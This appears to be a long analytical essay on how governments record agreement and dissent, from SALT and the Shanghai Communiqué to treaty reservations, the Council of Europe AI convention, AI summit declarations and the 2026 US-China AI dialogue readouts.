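Accounts differ on how clear the American warning was. According to the Heritage Foundation, the United States had told the Soviet side that it would treat any missile above 70 cubic metres as heavy. Kissinger told the council that the United States had never explained exactly what it meant by "significantly". His account fits the written record better, because the attachment has no figure in cubic metres.

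Unilateral statements can achieve more when they match. The Interim Agreement was due to expire on 3 October 1977, before the two sides had finished its successor. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's overview, *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Treaty (SALT I)*, records that the United States announced on 23 September that it would keep honouring the agreement if the Soviet Union did the same. The Soviet Union made a similar announcement two days later. Each government could stop as soon as the other did, so neither had to rely on the other's signature. The earlier statement on heavy missiles, by contrast, had offered the Soviet Union nothing in return for restraint.

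### What the Standing Consultative Commission could settle

The two governments took disputes like the one over the SS-19 to the Standing Consultative Commission, which they had set up under the ABM Treaty and also used for the Interim Agreement. Each side appointed a commissioner, a deputy and advisers, who met in Geneva. Besides compliance, they could discuss "related situations which may be considered ambiguous", so a government could ask about something odd without accusing the other side of cheating. The commission had no judges and could not impose penalties.

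The United States raised the SS-19 in the Standing Consultative Commission in January 1975. The Soviet side answered that the Interim Agreement limited launchers, not missiles, and that the parties had resolved the matter in 1972. In April the two commissioners deferred it to the SALT II talks. They could hardly have done more, since their governments had tried and failed to agree on a definition of a "heavy" missile three years earlier.

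The commission did better with questions of fact and with practices that one side could change at little cost.

| Question | Who raised it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Were new Soviet silos of a different design meant for missiles? | United States | The Soviet side said that they were launch-control centres. After further intelligence, the United States accepted this in 1977 |
| Had the Soviet Union tested an air-defence radar against strategic missiles? | United States | The Soviet side denied it, but the suspicious activity stopped soon after the question |
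| Were American shelters over silos hiding work from satellites? | Soviet Union | The United States said that they only kept out the weather. It cut their size by almost half in 1977 and stopped using them in May 1979 |

The commission's rules kept its proceedings private unless both commissioners agreed to publish them. Robert Buchheim, the US commissioner in 1979, told the senators that this privacy had made the exchanges candid and contributed substantially to the commission's success. Graybeal agreed, though he thought it was worth reconsidering whether to publish the results.

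The secrecy that allowed this candour meant that the public learned late, or from leaks, how the two governments had settled their disputes. The Soviet side complained in 1975 about press reports of alleged violations, and again in 1978 when the United States released a paper on compliance. Minutes of the Standing Consultative Commission (1974) remained secret until December 2003. Even the Defense Department's paper acknowledged that withholding the facts may have contributed to rumours and false allegations.

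### Jointly signed definitions in SALT II

President Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed the SALT II agreement, the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1979), in Vienna on 18 June 1979. They also signed a long set of agreed statements and common understandings. In 1972, by contrast, the heads of delegation initialled the agreed statements, and the common understandings were oral exchanges.

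This time the treaty itself defined a heavy ICBM as one with a greater launch-weight or throw-weight than the heaviest light ICBM either side had in service when the treaty was signed. Two agreed statements defined launch-weight as the weight of the fully loaded missile, and throw-weight as the combined weight of its warhead-carrying vehicles, the devices that aim and release them, and aids for getting past defences. A common understanding specified which devices counted.

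The American and Soviet governments took years to agree on the definition of a heavy ICBM. In March 1975 Fred Iklé, the head of the US arms-control agency, said that he wanted to use throw-weight, and Kissinger replied that the Soviet side would never accept it. Later that year, in a paper accompanying the *SALT Two Joint Draft Text* (1975), American officials still listed the definition among the unresolved issues.

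In a common understanding to the SALT II treaty, both sides described the SS-19 as the heaviest of the light ICBMs. This kept the Soviet missile in the category Moscow wanted and gave the United States an upper limit for later light missiles. Kissinger had sought much the same result in 1975, when he proposed drawing the line between light and heavy missiles at the SS-19.

The parties also clarified the rule on silos by limiting growth to 32 percent of a silo's original internal volume and letting each side choose whether to increase the diameter, the depth or both. The figure is very probably 1.15² − 1, the largest volume increase SALT I would have allowed if a silo's diameter alone grew by 15 percent.

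Finally, the United States and the Soviet Union improved how they deferred unresolved issues. In 1972 the United States dropped its demand for a ban on mobile ICBMs and left the subject for later talks, stating only that it would consider their deployment "inconsistent with the objectives" of the agreement. The Soviet Union promised nothing. For SALT II, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the two governments planned a separate protocol of about three years to cover mobile ICBMs and other unresolved issues. Under an agreed statement, mobile launchers would fall under the treaty's ordinary limits when the protocol ended unless the parties agreed to ban them, so neither side could escape all limits by refusing to continue the talks.

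SALT II failed despite its better definitions. *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* recounts that the Senate never approved it and that, although both governments said they would respect its limits, President Ronald Reagan later announced that the United States would no longer base decisions about its forces on SALT standards.

The SALT format suits parties that share a purpose but may read a word differently, because they can fix its meaning in an agreed statement before the difference matters. The Soviet Union wanted room for a bigger missile, so the dispute over "heavy" was largely a conflict of aims, even though it looked like a difference over meaning. A unilateral statement could record that conflict for later readers, but only a further bargain could end it.

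### Separate positions in the Shanghai Communiqué

The Shanghai Communiqué, which the United States and China issued on 27 February 1972 at the end of Nixon's visit, gives a lot of space to the two governments' conflicting aims. They did not yet have diplomatic relations and supported opposite sides in Vietnam and Korea. Kissinger, who negotiated much of the text, wrote in his memoirs that the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, had rejected an American draft that played down the differences and had insisted on stating them openly.

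The 1972 Shanghai Communiqué alternates between passages in which "the U.S. side" or "the Chinese side" states its own view and passages in which both speak together. Each side gives its own position on Indochina, Korea, Japan and South Asia. Together they declare, among other things, that neither should seek hegemony in the Asia-Pacific region and that they will expand trade and stay in contact.

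The hardest subject was Taiwan, where the rival Chinese government was based and the United States kept troops. The Chinese side declared that Taiwan was a province of China and that all American forces must leave. The American side acknowledged that Chinese on both sides of the strait maintained that there was one China, and said that it "does not challenge that position", but it did not say that Taiwan belonged to the People's Republic. It also reaffirmed its interest in a peaceful settlement and named the withdrawal of its forces as an ultimate objective.

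Unlike with the unilateral statements in SALT I, each government had negotiated over the other's words in these passages and agreed to publish them in a joint document. China could accept that the document stated the American position accurately without sharing that position. Neither government could later claim to be surprised by the other's view, as either might after issuing separate readouts. The same two governments chose separate readouts for their AI talks in 2026.

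The design works less well once the parties combine their separate positions in shared wording. When the United States and China established diplomatic relations in 1979, the United States again used the verb "acknowledges" for the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China. The Chinese text of 1972 had translated the verb with a phrase close to "is aware of", but the 1979 text used *chengren*, which can also mean "recognises". The two governments have interpreted that sentence differently ever since.

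Stating separate positions works for disputes over aims or principles that neither side can give up and that need not be settled before the two cooperate on something else. It is a poor way to restrain conduct. The communiqué set no date for the United States to withdraw its forces and did not require China to renounce the use of force, so neither could accuse the other of breaking a deadline or limit.

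### Leaving claims undecided in Antarctica

The twelve states that signed the Antarctic Treaty in December 1959 disagreed about sovereignty there, and cooperation could have made the dispute worse. Seven of them claimed parts of the continent, and the claims of Argentina, Chile and the United Kingdom overlapped. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of these claims but reserved the right to make their own.

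In international law a state can strengthen its title to territory by acting as the sovereign there, for example by running a post office, and can weaken it by failing to protest when others do so. A new research station could thus become evidence of ownership, and a claimant that let foreign inspectors in might seem to be giving something up. Under Article IV the parties removed both effects:

- signing the treaty does not give up any existing claim, or any basis for one, and does not change a party's position on whether to recognise the claims of others;
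- nothing that anyone does while the treaty is in force can be a basis for "asserting, supporting or denying" a claim, and no party may make a new claim or enlarge an old one.

Under the second provision, a visit does not count as a concession, so the parties could give one another the right to inspect any station in Antarctica at any time. The provision also let them ban military bases and nuclear explosions without first deciding who owned the land.

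Article IV has not changed what the claimants want. Argentina arranged for a pregnant woman to travel to its Esperanza Base, where she gave birth in January 1978 to the first person known to have been born on the continent. The birth could not support Argentina's claim while the treaty was in force, but a government might still want such facts on record in case the treaty ever ends.

SALT I had a weaker clause of this kind. In Article VII the parties agreed that their obligations would not prejudice the terms of a later agreement, but they did not agree that weapons deployed in the meantime could not improve a side's position. The Soviet Union deployed the SS-19 while the two sides still disagreed about what counted as a "heavy" missile, and in SALT II they used the SS-19 as the upper limit for a light one.

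A clause like Article IV suits disagreements about rights or legal status, if the parties can do the practical work without resolving them. For instance, governments could exchange reports of AI incidents on the understanding that a report is not an admission of responsibility. Such a clause could not have replaced a definition of a heavy missile, because neither side could apply the ban on converting launchers without knowing which missiles it covered.

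## How can a state accept part of an agreement and refuse the rest?

Two governments can write their differences into a text together, but when fifty negotiate, one may dislike a single article that the others have settled and do not want to reopen. It can stay out, or join and put on record what it refuses. If the text is a treaty, international law sets out who has a say in such a refusal and what it changes, while for political texts governments rely on diplomatic habit.

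### What a reservation does to each pair of states

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) allows a state to consent to part of a treaty only if the treaty permits this or the other contracting states agree. Some treaties permit partial consent, such as the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which a state can join by accepting any two of its protocols.

If a treaty does not let states choose which provisions to accept, a state can try a reservation. Article 2(1)(d) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines this as a unilateral statement, "however phrased or named", that a state makes when it signs, ratifies or otherwise joins a treaty, and that "purports to exclude or to modify" the legal effect of certain provisions for that state. Under Articles 19 to 23, whether the reservation has that effect depends on what the treaty allows and on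 how each of the other states responds.

Suppose that states A, B and C are among many negotiating a treaty that requires each party to notify the others of a serious AI incident within 24 hours. A ratifies with a reservation that changes the deadline to 72 hours. B accepts the reservation. C objects, but does not oppose having the treaty in force between itself and A.

| Pair | Deadline for notifying each other | Reason |
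|---|---|---|
| A and B | 72 hours | An accepted reservation changes the provision for both states to the same extent |
| A and C | No fixed deadline | C has blocked the 72 hours, but A never agreed to the 24 |
| B and C | 24 hours | A's reservation does not affect dealings between other parties |

In the middle row, where C objects to A's reservation, the provision does not apply between them "to the extent of the reservation". A's reservation concerned only the deadline, so A and C very probably still have to notify each other, but without a deadline. C therefore does not get the 24-hour deadline it wanted, despite objecting.

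An objection would achieve even less if A had excluded the whole duty to notify. According to the International Law Commission's *Guide to Practice on Reservations to Treaties* (2011), neither B nor C could then demand notifications from A, and neither would owe A any. C could go further and declare that the treaty is not in force between itself and A, but it would then lose everything else A had promised.

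Under the Vienna rules, a state also accepts a reservation if it doesn't object within twelve months of being notified, unless the treaty provides otherwise. A state that joins after that period can object until the day it joins. The SALT I attachment had no such rule, so readers had to guess whether the missing Soviet reply on heavy missiles meant consent.

The example works because each state owes the notification to another state. Suppose the treaty instead required each party to protect its own population by testing AI models before release, and A excluded that duty. B could not skip its own tests in return, because B would not owe them to A. The International Law Commission makes this exception for duties that by their nature do not apply reciprocally. Most human rights obligations are of this kind.

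### When a reservation is not available

A treaty may forbid reservations, or allow only certain ones. If it does neither, a state still may not make a reservation that is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. The International Law Commission considers a reservation incompatible if it affects an essential element of the treaty and so impairs the treaty's reason for existing.

The test would matter for AI agreements with inspections. According to the Commission, a reservation against a monitoring clause is not in itself incompatible unless the clause is essential to the treaty or the treaty's purpose is to set up the monitoring. A state could thus probably join a broad AI safety treaty and reserve against one inspection clause, but it could not do so if the purpose of the treaty was to inspect data centres.

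A reservation needs every party's acceptance if only a few states negotiate the treaty and each consents on the condition that all of them apply the whole of it. This rule would very likely cover a limit on training compute among four or five governments, since none of them would want to be the only one with a cap.

Reservations do not exist in treaties between two states. If one state signs and then asks for a change, the International Law Commission treats this as an attempt to get the other to modify the treaty. If the United States or China objected to a sentence in a treaty between them, they would therefore have to renegotiate it or make agreed and unilateral statements like those used in SALT I.

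### Interpretive declarations

A state that accepts a provision can record how it reads the wording by making an interpretive declaration, which specifies or clarifies the meaning of a treaty without excluding any of it. In practice, these declarations are often hard to distinguish from reservations. The International Law Commission took up the subject partly because the Vienna Convention was ambiguous about the distinction.

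Under the International Law Commission's 2011 guide on reservations to treaties, whether a statement is a reservation or an interpretation depends on the legal effect the state is trying to produce. The statement's title is only an indication of that effect. Suppose a treaty requires notification of "serious AI incidents" but does not define them. A state that declares, "We understand this to include near misses," is interpreting an open term. If a state declares, "We understand this to exclude incidents at private companies," and the treaty as a whole plainly covers companies, the statement is a reservation, whatever the state calls it, because it removes part of the obligation.

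Some states declare that they consent to the treaty only if it has a certain meaning. The Commission applies the rules on reservations to these conditional declarations. If the treaty forbids reservations, the Commission presumes that a statement is not one, but the presumption fails when the statement in fact excludes or changes an obligation, whatever the state calls it.

In a treaty with only two parties, an interpretive declaration that the other party accepts becomes what lawyers call an authentic interpretation, meaning it has the authority of the parties themselves. Semenov's 1972 answer on the size of silos would probably qualify today. The American definition of a heavy missile would not, because the Soviet side never accepted it.

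### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The first binding international treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (Council of Europe, 2024), uses several of these devices. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the European Union, opened the treaty for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Its parties must keep activities involving AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

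Article 34 of the convention permits only one reservation. A federal state may limit its obligations to what its constitution lets the central government do, provided that the central government itself applies the convention.

The negotiators could be strict about reservations because they had put most of the exceptions into the text. A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, although these activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. The convention does not cover national defence. It also does not cover research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The research exception matters for testing frontier AI before release.

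An exception in the text has the same practical effect as a reservation by every party, but it does not show which states wanted it. If the convention had covered defence and twenty states had made reservations to exclude it, readers could see which states they were.

The most disputed question was whether the convention should cover private companies. During the negotiations, Euractiv reported that the United States led a group of states that wanted to limit it to public bodies, while the European Commission wanted companies included. In the final text, Article 3(1)(b) requires every party to address the risks from private actors but lets each party choose how. A party can apply the convention's principles and obligations to them directly, or it can take "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or when it ratifies.

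Both options require a party to address risks from private actors, but they can bind AI developers to different degrees. The explanatory report by the Council of Europe (2024), a guide to the text and not an authoritative interpretation, describes this duty as binding. But it adds that parties do not necessarily need new legislation and may use administrative or voluntary measures. One party could therefore comply by imposing the convention's obligations on its AI developers by law, and another by relying largely on promises its developers had made.

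When a treaty lets a state choose between two duties, the choice is not a reservation, because the state is not excluding anything. The International Law Commission therefore leaves statements made under such option clauses outside its guide on reservations. The Vienna Convention requires only that the state make clear which provision it has chosen.

The Dutch government's Treaty Database entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, lists 20 states and the European Union as signatories as of 15 June 2026, when Albania became the latest to sign. The states include the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and Israel. Only three signatories had declared a choice.

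| Party | Declared | Choice on private actors |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | At signature, September 2024 | Will apply the convention's principles and obligations to them |
| Ukraine | At signature, May 2025 | Will take "other appropriate measures", which it does not name |
| European Union | At ratification, May 2026 | Will apply the principles and obligations through its AI Act |

These declarations vary in how much they reveal. Norway's is short and complete. The European Union names the law it will use, so anyone can look up what it requires of companies, but the EU can also amend that law. Ukraine's declaration closely follows the treaty's wording and shows only which of the two options Ukraine picked. According to the explanatory report, the declarations are meant to provide legal certainty and transparency, and Ukraine's provides little of either. Parties must report within two years of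 joining on what they have done, which should eventually supply the missing detail.

A party may also change its declaration at any time, without anyone else's consent. Norway could move to "other appropriate measures" by sending a letter to the Secretary General.

The Treaty Database's change log lists the Ukrainian and European declarations under "added reservation". A reader who took that label literally would wrongly conclude that both parties had done something the convention forbids. The log also includes a second Ukrainian declaration, made under a separate article about territory, that the convention will not apply in areas under Russian occupation until Ukraine regains control.

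The European Union is the only party on the Dutch list that has ratified the convention, which it did on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026). The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. The European Union is not a member, so four more ratifications are needed, three of them by member states. Until then, signatories have only the general duty under the Vienna Convention not to defeat the object and purpose of a treaty they have signed. The eighteen signatories that have not declared a choice can wait until they ratify to do so, and for now the record does not show what the American or British signature would mean for AI companies.

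### Dissociation from a political text

A political declaration creates no legal obligation, so a state does not need a reservation to avoid being bound by it. The state may still want to keep others from quoting the text against it later. At the United Nations, where the General Assembly adopts most of its resolutions without a vote, delegations customarily do this in two ways.

A state can join the consensus and give an explanation of position, which says how it understands the text. Turkey did this in the autonomous weapons group when it explained what "must" and "control" meant. If the Assembly votes, diplomats call the same kind of statement an explanation of vote. A stronger option is dissociation, in which the state announces that it does not join a paragraph, or the whole text, but lets the others adopt it.

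In September 2024 the General Assembly adopted the Pact for the Future and its annex, the Global Digital Compact, in which governments agreed to create the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI. Russia tried to add an amendment about non-interference in states' domestic affairs, but the Assembly voted 143 to 7, with 15 abstentions, not to consider it. The Assembly then adopted the Pact without a vote, and Argentina dissociated itself from it. The vote on Russia's amendment recorded how many states were unwilling to reopen the text. Argentina's dissociation required nothing of the other governments, and Argentina can cite it whenever someone claims that all members of the United Nations support the Pact.

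A dissociation works quite differently from a reservation, even though both let a state refuse a passage:

- other states do not have to accept it, and their silence about it has no legal meaning;
- it changes nothing between the other states and its author, because there was no obligation to change;
- it appears in the record of the meeting and not in the resolution.

The main weakness of explanations of position is that a later reader has to know one exists in order to look for it. A depositary, the office that keeps a treaty's official papers, circulates every reservation to the parties and lists it with the treaty, but nobody does this for explanations of position.

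### Split paragraphs in the G20

The G20, a group of large economies, works by consensus and has sometimes recorded disagreements in its declarations. When its leaders met in Hamburg in July 2017, the United States had just announced that it would leave the Paris Agreement on climate change, which all the other members supported.

The Hamburg declaration attributes each position on the Paris Agreement to those who hold it. The leaders together "take note" of the American decision to withdraw. The United States then states its own policy, and "the Leaders of the other G20 members" declare the agreement irreversible. The Shanghai Communiqué used the same method, but here nineteen members are on one side and one is on the other. Readers can see exactly who disagrees and about what, and the United States could sign everything else.

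This clarity had a drawback for the others, because a government that is offered its own paragraph will add content of its own. The United States used its passage to promise to help other countries use fossil fuels "more cleanly and efficiently", and that promise became part of a declaration in the name of the whole G20.

The Bali declaration of November 2022 had to address Russia's invasion of Ukraine with Russia taking part in the negotiations. It reads, "Most members strongly condemned the war in Ukraine", and soon afterwards, "There were other views and different assessments of the situation and sanctions." Russia could accept these sentences because they accurately described the discussion and did not require Russia to condemn anything.

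A reader cannot tell from "most" how many members are meant or which ones. The drafters partly made up for this by citing a General Assembly resolution of March 2022 together with its vote, 141 to 5 with 35 abstentions. The public voting record shows that, among G20 members, Russia voted against the resolution and China, India and South Africa abstained, so the G20 did not have to name these countries itself.

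This compromise lasted about three months. When finance ministers met in Bengaluru in February 2023, Russia and China would not repeat the two paragraphs on the war. India, which held the chair, issued a chair's summary instead, with a footnote saying that all members except Russia and China had agreed to the paragraphs. The footnote is more informative than anything in the Bali text. The episode also shows that a government's consent to a sentence one year is weak evidence that it will accept the same sentence the next.

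### Who refused what at the AI summits

The AI summits have not used split paragraphs. A government puts its name to the whole declaration or leaves it off.

| Summit | What the text asked for | Who endorsed it | Notable refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | Work on identifying the thresholds at which frontier AI would pose severe risks | 27 countries and the European Union, including the United States and United Kingdom | China |
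| Paris, February 2025 | Open, inclusive, ethical and sustainable AI | About 60 countries and organisations, including China | United States, United Kingdom |
| Military AI summit (REAIM), A Coruña, February 2026 | Twenty principles, on matters such as human responsibility, chains of command and testing | 35 of the 85 countries present | United States, China |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Voluntary cooperation on wider access to AI, its benefits and its security | 88 countries and organisations at first, more later | Neither the United States nor China |

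A missing signature reveals very little about a state's objections. China took part in the ministers' meeting in Seoul but did not sign, although it had signed the declaration of the first AI summit at Bletchley Park six months earlier. The record does not show whether it objected to the passage on thresholds, to another passage, or to signing alongside the other states.

The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration for almost opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, so the Americans seem to have thought that the text pointed towards too much governance. The British government said that the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security, so it seems to have thought that the text offered too little. The two refusals look identical on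 the list of signatories, and we know the reasons only because both governments gave them publicly.

Dissociation would not have helped the United Kingdom much, because a state dissociates itself from paragraphs in the text, and the United Kingdom objected mostly to what the text left out. An explanation of position suits that kind of objection better, because a state can raise any subject in it.

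The United States and China both endorsed the call to action at the first REAIM summit in The Hague in 2023. Three years later, neither signed the much more specific text at A Coruña, and Reuters reported that fewer than half of the countries present did. This is a worse sign for human control of military AI than the number of signatures suggests, because the behaviour of these two states matters most.

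Two weeks later both of them endorsed the New Delhi declaration. The head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, had told the same summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. The two positions are consistent because the declaration contains no concrete commitments. It has no threshold, test or deadline, and its proposals are voluntary, so a government that opposes all international rules on AI can sign it without giving anything up.

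The number of endorsers also needs a date, because articles that give different totals may all be correct. The first count, on 21 February 2026, was 88 (86 countries and two international organisations), and it rose to about 90 as others joined in the following days.

The four summits in the table had different subjects and different governments, so they cannot show how much of the difference in support came from the wording. In the two summits of February 2026, the text with less content won more support. Paris does not fit that pattern, because the United States refused its text even though it was hardly demanding. The United States had also changed governments between Seoul and Paris, and the A Coruña text dealt with weapons, on which large military powers are always more cautious.

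### Do exceptions empty an agreement?

One objection to all these devices is that a state could get credit for joining an agreement while refusing every term that would require it to change what it does. A long list of parties would then hide how little they had promised.

When the United States ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1992, it reserved the right to execute people for crimes they had committed as minors, which the covenant forbids. It also declared that the covenant's main articles could not be enforced directly in American courts. Eleven European states objected to the reservation on executions, but the covenant remained in force between them and the United States. The United States continued to execute juvenile offenders until its Supreme Court ended the practice in 2005.

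Eric Neumayer's *Qualified Ratification* (2007) found that liberal democracies attached more reservations, understandings and declarations to the main UN human rights treaties than other countries did. This suggests that reservations are not mainly a trick for insincere states, since repressive governments would then be expected to use them most. Neumayer's explanation was that liberal democracies take the treaties seriously. They expect their courts, opposition and newspapers to hold them to every article, so they read the articles carefully before signing. A dictator who doesn't expect to be held to the treaty can ratify all of it without comment.

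Neumayer's result does not fit well with the idea that reservations are mostly a sign of bad faith, but it is a correlation that has other possible explanations. Democracies may have more lawyers and longer ratification procedures. He also counted declarations together with reservations, so part of the difference could come from states that explained an article without refusing any of it.

McKibben and Western, in *'Reserved Ratification'* (2020), also studied when states enter reservations as they ratify human rights treaties. They treat the reservation as part of the decision to ratify, in which a government weighs the burdens the treaty would impose on it. On this view, the government chooses among staying out, joining with a reservation and joining without one.

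In *Reserving Rights* (2020), Zvobgo, Sandholtz and Mulesky focused on the treaties rather than the states. They coded each provision of human rights treaties by how strong and precise the obligation was and whether it required action at home, then looked at which provisions attracted reservations. States were more likely to reserve against the demanding ones. This suggests that governments do not reserve at random or out of general hostility, but it also supports half of the critics' case, that states most often refuse the provisions that would change the most.

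These studies explain which states enter reservations and against what. The objection, however, is about whether a treaty achieves more with reservations than it would have without them, which the studies do not measure. This is hard to measure because researchers can see which states joined with a reservation, but not what those states would have done if the treaty had forbidden it.

A made-up treaty with ten provisions shows why this matters. If it forbids reservations, 60 states join. If it allows them, 20 more states join and each excludes one provision, but 15 of the original 60 now take the opportunity to exclude one as well. Counting one obligation for each provision that a state accepts, the totals are

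- reservations forbidden: 60 × 10 = 600;
- reservations allowed: 45 × 10 + 35 × 9 = 765.

Allowing reservations can bring more states into an agreement while reducing the number that accept a particular provision. Suppose 60 states would join if reservations were banned and 80 would join if they were allowed, 35 of them with reservations. If all 35 exclude the provision on inspections, only 45 states accept inspections, down from 60. An outside observer would see 80 parties and 35 reservations, but could not tell which 20 states joined only because reservations were allowed and which 15 would otherwise have accepted inspections.

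Laurence Helfer's *Not Fully Committed?* (2006) gives the best argument for expecting the first effect to be larger. He treats reservations as one of several tools that treaty drafters can use to manage risk, along with clauses that let a state suspend its obligations or withdraw. A government that is unsure how burdensome a treaty will be may join if it can exclude the provision that worries it. If it cannot, it may stay out, insist on a weaker text for everyone, or join and later leave. Forbidding reservations therefore does not make every state that would have reserved commit fully. The argument is theoretical, and Helfer did not claim to have measured how often each outcome occurs, but it explains why counting reservations overstates the damage.

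How far this research applies to AI depends on the agreement. The Council of Europe's convention is close to a human rights treaty. Its parties owe most of their duties to people in their own territory, so people in Norway are no less protected if Ukraine regulates its companies more lightly. The research is a reasonable guide to agreements like this, and states would probably refuse a demanding article on private developers more often than a general one on human dignity.

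Limits on training compute are different, because if one of two rivals exempts its military laboratories from a cap, the other gains nothing by keeping to the cap and may be in danger if it does. We can learn little about such cases from the studies, because a state gains no advantage over others by torturing its prisoners. Arms-control negotiators have usually been unwilling to risk such exemptions. The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty forbid reservations to their main articles, and the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines forbids reservations completely.

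## How have the United States and China recorded their AI talks?

The United States and China set out their differences in one document in the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, but they have recorded their AI talks in separate readouts. Outsiders therefore have to compare two accounts to work out what both governments accepted. If the same wording appears in both, that is strong evidence of agreement, because two governments are unlikely to choose the same words by chance. Wording found in only one readout is that government's claim, which the other has not confirmed.

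### The talks under President Biden

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold official AI talks when they met in California in November 2023. The White House wrote that both leaders saw a need to address the risks of advanced AI systems through government talks. Beijing listed an intergovernmental dialogue on AI among several new areas of cooperation, without mentioning risks in that line. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes a similar difference in the talks that followed. Washington treated them as a specialised channel for managing risk, while Beijing seemed to regard them as another basis for a stable relationship, much like earlier talks on climate.

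American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. Both governments afterwards described the exchange as constructive, but each account included only its own side's complaint. The Americans wrote that they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese wrote that they had objected to American restrictions on China's AI sector.

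Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* (2024) translated a Chinese press release from August 2024 on talks between China's foreign-policy chief, Wang Yi, and the US national security adviser, Jake Sullivan. The release pointed to a second round of intergovernmental AI talks, which did not take place under Biden. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) wrote in early September 2026 that the two countries had gone more than two years without an official AI dialogue.

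In Lima in November 2024, the two presidents affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the most specific result of the Biden years, and the Asia Society called it the only concrete AI understanding between the two countries so far. A machine that decided on its own to launch a nuclear weapon would clearly contradict it.

The Geneva channel did not continue after the US administration changed. The Asia Society attributes this mainly to how the governments had staffed the channel. A joint statement would probably not have kept it going.

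### A new dialogue in May 2026

Donald Trump and Xi revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of it first, and the Chinese Foreign Ministry confirmed it on 19 May, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. The ministry was answering a journalist's question. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the ministry's spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said the presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments. He gave no date or subjects for it.

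Liu (2026), of the Council on Foreign Relations, compared the US and Chinese readouts of the whole summit and found "a mutually useful ambiguity". Both governments claimed stability, but Washington promoted deals and Beijing a doctrine.

The wording of such texts can still converge. In May, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) based the relationship on "fairness and reciprocity". By September, the American and Chinese texts both had "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". Negotiators had added "respect", even though the governments never signed a joint statement.

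### The September texts side by side

The first AI talks of the new series left almost no record. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September to discuss trade. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers their discussion of AI in one sentence that adds nothing to the headline. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that four days later the Chinese Commerce Ministry called the discussion the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultations.

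The White House published its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), on the evening of 25 September, the day Xi's state visit to Washington ended. Beijing did not immediately comment, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, but released its own list of eight outcomes the next day. The American wording in the table comes from The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and the Chinese wording comes from the official English version, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

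| Item | White House, 25 September | China, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Incident channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
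| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Terminology | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | Not among the eight outcomes. In a separate statement, China "respects the US side's wording" |

In the second and third rows, the two readouts differ only in the name of the technology. The governments very probably agreed on these sentences and then each inserted its own term. On these two points, the separate readouts are almost as good as a joint statement, and neither government could easily deny having agreed to a channel.

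The wordings in the fourth row differ slightly, because "by November" allows an earlier meeting and "in November" does not. Neither government specified what an "exchange" was, so the term might include a conversation between the presidents or only a formal session of officials. The Korea Times took the phrase to refer to the presidents' planned meeting in Shenzhen.

Even the first meeting is hard to identify. On 8 October, two weeks after the Commerce Ministry announced a first dialogue, a Bloomberg reporter asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry when the new mechanism would first meet. Spokesperson Mao Ning suggested asking the department in charge, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (2026). She did not mention the September talks. The two ministries may have meant different things by a first meeting, or the Foreign Ministry may have preferred not to speak for another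 department.

### Did China agree to say "super intelligence"?

Trump wrote after the talks that Xi "seemed to like" the new name. The White House went further and listed the name change as agreed by the two leaders. According to NDTV Profit's *China-US AI Talks*, the Chinese Foreign Ministry responded only when asked about the term in the US readout. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* quotes the ministry as saying that China "attaches importance to the US side's position and respects the US side's wording". The ministry added that all parties could discuss the matter and "seek consensus", which suggests they had not yet reached one.

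NDTV's *$30-Billion Tariff Cut, AI Dialogue*, a syndicated report, could give English-language readers a different impression. It rendered the same statement as Beijing having "valued" Washington's use of the term, which sounds much closer to approval. When governments rely on separate texts in two languages, readers' understanding also depends on translators the governments do not control.

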